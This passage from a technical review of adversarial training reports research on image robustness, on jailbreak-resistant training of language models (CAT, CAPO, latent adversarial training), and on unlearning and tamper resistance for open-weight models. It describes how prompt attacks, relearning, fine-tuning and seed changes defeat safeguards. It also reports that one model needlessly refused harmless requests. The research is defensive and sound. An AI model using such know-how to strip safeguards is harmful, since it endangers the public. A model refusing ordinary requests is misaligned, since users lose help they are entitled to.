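| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations does well under the ℓ2 attacks but loses most of its robustness under the ℓ1 attacks. MSD training lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by 2.2 points, but triples accuracy under all attacks. If PGD always found the exact maximum, MAX would already train on the worst perturbation in the combined set. Its weaker result is another sign of how much adversarial training depends on the quality of the inner search.

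The network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations is vulnerable even to ℓ1 attacks. It resists the ℓ1 version of PGD, the attack used in its training, reasonably well, but it does not resist attacks that don't use gradients. Training had therefore taught it to make PGD's search fail, without making it robust to ℓ1 perturbations in general.

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was 90.3% under ℓ∞ attacks, 13.6% under ℓ2 and 4.2% under ℓ1. This may be because such networks learn thresholds, which do not stop an attacker who can change a few pixels by a large amount. MSD's accuracy under all attacks was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for MAX, and its network had fewer threshold filters.

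Training on a union of norms protects against the norms in that union, which the defender must choose in advance. Robustness also extends to some other perturbations. In the experiments that compared SAM with adversarial training, it extended to distortions of an image's shape and to perturbations up to twice the size allowed in training. The published comparison with SAM is too doubtful to settle whether adversarial training helps or harms performance on images with fog, noise or blur.

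Even with the norm and the perturbation budget fixed, a new attack can be much stronger than an old one. Zhang and colleagues tested a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network against adversarial examples made on other models. Examples from a standard network lowered its accuracy only from 85.5% to 84.4%, but examples from a TRADES network lowered it to 66.0%. High accuracy on transferred examples may therefore only mean that the surrogate, the model used to make them, was a poor choice.

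### Exact theory for simplified models

Two papers from 2026 give precise results about adversarial training by simplifying the model, the data or the attacker. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) describes the whole course of training for models that depend on the input only through one weighted sum, such as linear regression and two-class logistic regression. The inputs come from two Gaussian classes whose covariance matrices share the same principal directions. Each training step uses a new example, and the attacker finds the exact worst perturbation. The worst-case loss varies randomly during training, but as the number of features grows, its path approaches a fixed curve determined by a system of differential equations.

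For least-squares regression on a single Gaussian class, Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees that training always moves closer to the best weights. Ordinary least squares without label noise does have such a rate. The worst-case loss shows where the difference comes from. If an example has error r, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε raises its squared error to

$$(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\theta\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

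Without an attack, every example has zero error at the best weights, so the updates stop there. Under attack, each example keeps an error of at least ε‖θ‖, so updates from individual examples keep changing the weights. The terms the attack adds also penalise large weights. When training converges, it reaches the solution of a regression with a standard squared penalty, whose strength depends on the training itself.

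In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study how the lowest achievable worst-case loss on n training examples relates to the lowest achievable on the full distribution. The learner may use any classifier, not only a neural network, and the loss is one minus the probability given to the correct class. The attacker may make perturbations of any size, but incurs a penalty that rises smoothly with the size.

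They give an example of the problem with a hard limit. Three equally likely classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can move each point by up to 1, measured by the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. All three points can be moved to (0, 0), where the learner can only guess, so the error is 2/3. If the third point lies even slightly further left, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the error drops to 1/3. A tiny change in the data can therefore cause a large jump in the worst-case loss, so the usual statistical methods fail.

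Kim and Kwon prove that, with the smooth cost, the lowest loss on the training set is normally distributed around its average, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. The proof requires a certain optimal solution to be unique, which they establish for two classes under further conditions. The average may differ from the loss on the full distribution, and they remove this bias only for a version of the problem that adds random noise to the data.

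They also bound how much worse a classifier learned from n examples is than the best possible one. For inputs with d ≥ 3 features, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, halving it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many examples, a number with 925 digits. A second version depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which may be far smaller. But even with an effective dimension of 20, halving the leading term would take about a million times as many examples. The number of examples that Schmidt and colleagues require grows only with √d because they assume that the data come from two Gaussian classes, which can be learned by simple averaging.

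## Min-max training of language models

An attacker can change an image's pixel values by any small amount, but words are discrete, so adversarial training of language models needs a different inner problem. Researchers first searched for harmful prompts directly, which was very slow, and later perturbed the numbers that represent the text inside the model. For models with public weights, they also train against an attacker who changes the weights.

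### Searching over text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and does all its later computation on these vectors. Attackers typically look for a prompt that makes the model answer a harmful request its developer trained it to refuse.

The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a step along it usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the attacker's gain is e − 5e², the current token is at e = 0, and the only other token is at e = 0.4. The gradient at the current token is positive, and the gain peaks at e = 0.1, where there is no token. Switching to the other token makes the attack worse, because it lowers the gain from 0 to −0.4.

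The attacker must therefore test candidate tokens by running the model on them. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 20 tokens, far too many to test them all. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) nevertheless built a search over candidate tokens into training, in a method called R2D2. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 used 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial prompt.

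### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by letting the attacker move each token's embedding in any direction, by a distance of at most ε. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. The attacker makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

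Their first method, CAT, then trains the model to prefer the safe answer under that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last term trains on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. The term for the harmful answer has no lower limit, so CAT almost stops rewarding further decreases once the loss passes a cut-off.

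The attacker's objective depends only on the harmful answer, while the learner's depends on both answers, so this is a bilevel problem. The attack takes ten steps along gradient signs, so the implicit term is zero at almost every θ, as in Fast-AT.

Their second method, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations as training data. Let h be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the safe and harmful answers under attack, minus the same quantity for the original model without an attack. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target is h = 2, so training aims to make the ratio under attack about 7.4 times the original model's ratio without an attack, and the loss rises if the ratio goes above that.

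Robustness to these embedding perturbations does not imply robustness to attacks in text, so whether it carries over has to be tested by experiment. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the typical length of an embedding. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 141% of that length apart, so the attacker usually can't turn one token into another, and it can't add tokens at all.

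The experiments covered five models with two to seven billion weights. On Zephyr-7B, one automated prompt attack succeeded on 10% of harmful requests after CAT and on 40% after R2D2. CAT made all five models more robust on average, but the same attack still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all three main attacks on every request. However, the tests used only 40 requests, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

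Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO but without any perturbation did not improve its robustness, so the gain depends on the inner attack. A single attack step worked about as well as ten but reduced ordinary performance slightly more. The correlation between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack was 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce, so this is weak evidence that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, can substitute for the text attack.

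The saving in computation is not in doubt:

| Method | Passes per adversarial example | Passes in all of training | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 165,632,000 | 1,567.8 |
| CAT | 20 | 234,000 | 3.2 |
| CAPO | 20 | 552,960 | 3.2 |

Xhonneux and colleagues say that their methods need 299 times less computation than R2D2, which is the ratio for CAPO. For CAT, the totals give a ratio of about 700. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per example.

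### Needless refusals

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may start to refuse harmless ones. Common benchmarks can miss this because they usually test the model without the chat template, the fixed text that marks the input as part of a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful training requests.

The R2D2 model often refused harmless requests. It would not respond to "Tell me a story" but did when the request was more polite, so it had partly learned to recognise a style of request instead of harmful content. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests, although CAT's scores on standard benchmarks were slightly lower than R2D2's.

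### Perturbing the hidden activations

Casper and colleagues (2024) applied the perturbation deeper in the network, to the vectors that one layer passes to the next. This is latent adversarial training. If f denotes the layers before the perturbation and g the layers after it, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

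The attacker here only pushes the model away from the desired answer y. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead have the attacker minimise the loss on a specific harmful answer ŷ, which again makes the problem bilevel. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them. They expected perturbations to hidden layers to expose those abilities better than perturbations to embeddings, because hidden layers represent more abstract features. The attack uses PGD on four layers, each with its own budget, and perturbs only the prompt positions.

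The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The first two columns summarise six kinds of attack, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Average attack success (%) | Most successful attack (%) | MMLU (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training | 6.0 | 14.3 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 1.8 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 99.8 |

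With the combined training, the best attack succeeds less than half as often as with refusal training alone, and the MMLU score falls by 2.6 points. The Llama-3 experiments include no model trained against embedding attacks alone, so they do not show how much the latent attacks add. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automated grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower.

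On Llama-2-7B, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.6% to 96.2% with the combined training and to 93.8% with R2D2. The combined training needed about nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combined training, a smaller gap than in passes. Training against an untargeted latent attacker gave similar robustness against some attacks and much worse robustness against others.

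Later researchers have kept the continuous attacks and added to them. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some text attacks to embedding attacks and takes about as long to run as CAT. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the computation needed to search over tokens as the reason for working with embeddings.

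Some theoretical work also examines why robustness carries over from embeddings to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The attacker perturbs the embeddings of all the examples during training and changes the last few examples themselves during testing. The model's embeddings are a linear function of its inputs, which makes the two attacks easier to relate than in a real language model with discrete tokens.

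### Unlearning and relearning

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, that is, continue its training on their own data. Monitoring and input filters do not stop an attacker who runs the model privately, and a few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to remove trained refusals.

Unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. The developer trains the model to do badly on a "forget" set and well on a "retain" set. But the knowledge often returns after fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, which researchers call relearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a perturbation v of the weights and apply SAM, which trains on the loss at the worst nearby weights, to the forget loss:

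$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta+v)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

A low forget loss means the model does badly on the forget set. In the objective, the attacker raises exactly this loss, but a real attacker would usually minimise an ordinary training loss on a few examples.

Fan and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Lower accuracy means better unlearning, and guessing gives 25%. NPO is a common unlearning method. The relearning in the middle three columns lasted one epoch.

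| Method | No relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with random weight noise | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |

SAM delays relearning but does not prevent it. With 60 examples, accuracy reaches 55%, more than three quarters of the way from 26% to the 63% reached without SAM. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falls from 44% to 42%. Random noise helps more here than it did for image classifiers, but SAM works much better than noise when relearning lasts three epochs.

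SAM also preserved the unlearning under prompt attacks, while plain NPO lost much of its effect. Fan and colleagues relate this to the evidence that SAM makes image classifiers more robust to perturbed inputs. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process both images and text, to remove hallucinations and keep them from returning after relearning.

### A small radius and a long attack

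SAM's inner problem covers only a tiny part of the weight changes that fine-tuning can make. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 for a model with about seven billion weights, which allows an average change of about 10⁻⁷ per weight. The first step of an optimiser such as Adam changes most weights by roughly the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ its length is about 1.7, some 170 times ρ. SAM's measured benefit must therefore come from how it changes the loss well beyond the radius, not from any guarantee within it. Enlarging the radius does not help, because at ρ = 0.1 the perturbations interfered with the unlearning.

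A model with a single weight shows how the two attackers differ. Suppose the attacker's loss is ½θ², which is zero when the removed knowledge is fully restored, and unlearning has moved the weight to θ = 1. Each fine-tuning step moves θ a tenth of the way back to zero.

| Attack | Weight afterwards | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst perturbation with ρ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
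| 1 fine-tuning step | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 10 fine-tuning steps | 0.35 | 0.061 |
| 64 fine-tuning steps | 0.001 | almost 0 |

A defence that holds against every weight perturbation of size 0.1 is useful only against the first step of a fine-tuning attack. To withstand a longer attack, the defender needs weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress, for example because the attacker's loss is high and almost flat over a wide region around them. A long enough attack may still move the weights out of that region.

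### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the fine-tuning attack itself inside the training loop. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts from a model that has already unlearned the material and then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

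Here attack(θ) is the weights after up to 64 steps of fine-tuning, L_TR measures how much harmful ability those weights have, and L_retain protects general ability. The objective has no radius, since the number of steps and the learning rate determine how far the weights move. The expectation averages over a chosen set of attacks, so the objective does not cover the worst possible attack.

For restricting knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues chose L_TR so that the defender maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack, which is highest when every token is equally likely. They had first tried having the defender maximise the loss that the attacker minimises, the cross-entropy on the forget set, but the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which it quickly fell. Maximising entropy kept the attacker's loss high throughout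 the simulated attack. The two players again have different objectives, so the problem is bilevel.

Computing the total gradient would require differentiating through all 64 steps. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, which ignores how the result of the attack depends on the starting point. SAM makes the same simplification for one step, but over 64 steps the error can be far larger. In the one-weight model, the total gradient is the gradient at the attacked weight times 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001, so the simplification overestimates it by a factor of almost 850. The sign is still correct in that model, but with billions of weights the direction can also be wrong.

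Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight GPUs with 750 outer updates and attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually lasting 500 steps. Each entry gives WMDP accuracy, in per cent, before the attacks and averaged after them. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, before / after | 31.2 / 64.9 | 27.5 / 46.0 | 29.5 / 42.2 |
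| TAR, before / after | 28.1 / 35.2 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 23.6 / 28.6 |

TAR keeps accuracy close to guessing, while RMU loses nearly all its effect. TAR also lowers general-knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, much more than the two-point drop with SAM in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. Harmless fine-tuning still works, as training on economics texts raised the biology-restricted model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%. But if users' data includes forget-set material, fine-tuning may make the model worse at everything.

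An average over attacks is also a poor measure of the most successful one, which a determined attacker would use. TAR was weaker against some attacks that differed from those in its training. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one such type to the training set, accuracy after that type of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR can therefore be patched, but it depends heavily on the defender foreseeing the attack.

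A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, prompt attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model (61.7% in the text of the paper) and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Independent tests of durability

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise is a defence that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. They used the original researchers' models and code, and kept their attacks within the threat models those researchers had stated. Changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples, made both defences fail in some runs. In two of the settings they tried, the worst of five runs left the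 RepNoise model almost as harmful as the same model without the defence. Other small changes to the test also produced very different results.

An attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result, as with random restarts of PGD. A defence tested on a single seed, or on the average of several, can therefore look much safer than it is.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They traced the result to a fault in a software library that had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. Their tests had therefore used only data orderings already used in TAR's training. After correcting the fault, they confirmed that robustness varies with the seed after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but found it consistent up to 500. They also found forget-set material in their retain data, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts, and report that retraining on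 clean data solved this. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from as many as 5,000 in the first version.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder, and ask defenders to limit their claims to threat models they have tested thoroughly. Tamirisa and colleagues agree that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that nobody can withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

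The problem with seeds remains. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with BECON, a newer defence, under two fine-tuning attacks. The table gives harmfulness scores, where lower is better.

| Defence | Attack 1, three seeds | Mean | Attack 2, three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7, 44.4, 36.9 | 32.3 | 9.6, 46.2, 42.2 | 32.7 |
| BECON | 27.5, 24.6, 24.6 | 25.6 | 34.3, 33.1, 32.9 | 33.4 |

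With the first seed alone, RepNoise looks much better than BECON under both attacks. Averaged over the three seeds, the two defences perform about equally under the second attack. Against an attacker who can try all three seeds, BECON is better by 17 points under the first attack and 12 under the second.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports similarly poor results from broader tests, in which well-known attacks raised success rates against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead seeks tamper resistance by filtering the model's pretraining data.

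### Use in deployed models

The experiments on CAT, latent adversarial training, TAR and SAM-based unlearning used research versions of open models with about two to eight billion weights. They do not show whether any developer trains its deployed models this way, or how well the methods would work on much larger models. Public information about open-weight models is also limited. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that leading developers rigorously test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards, and noted that Meta generally published no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.
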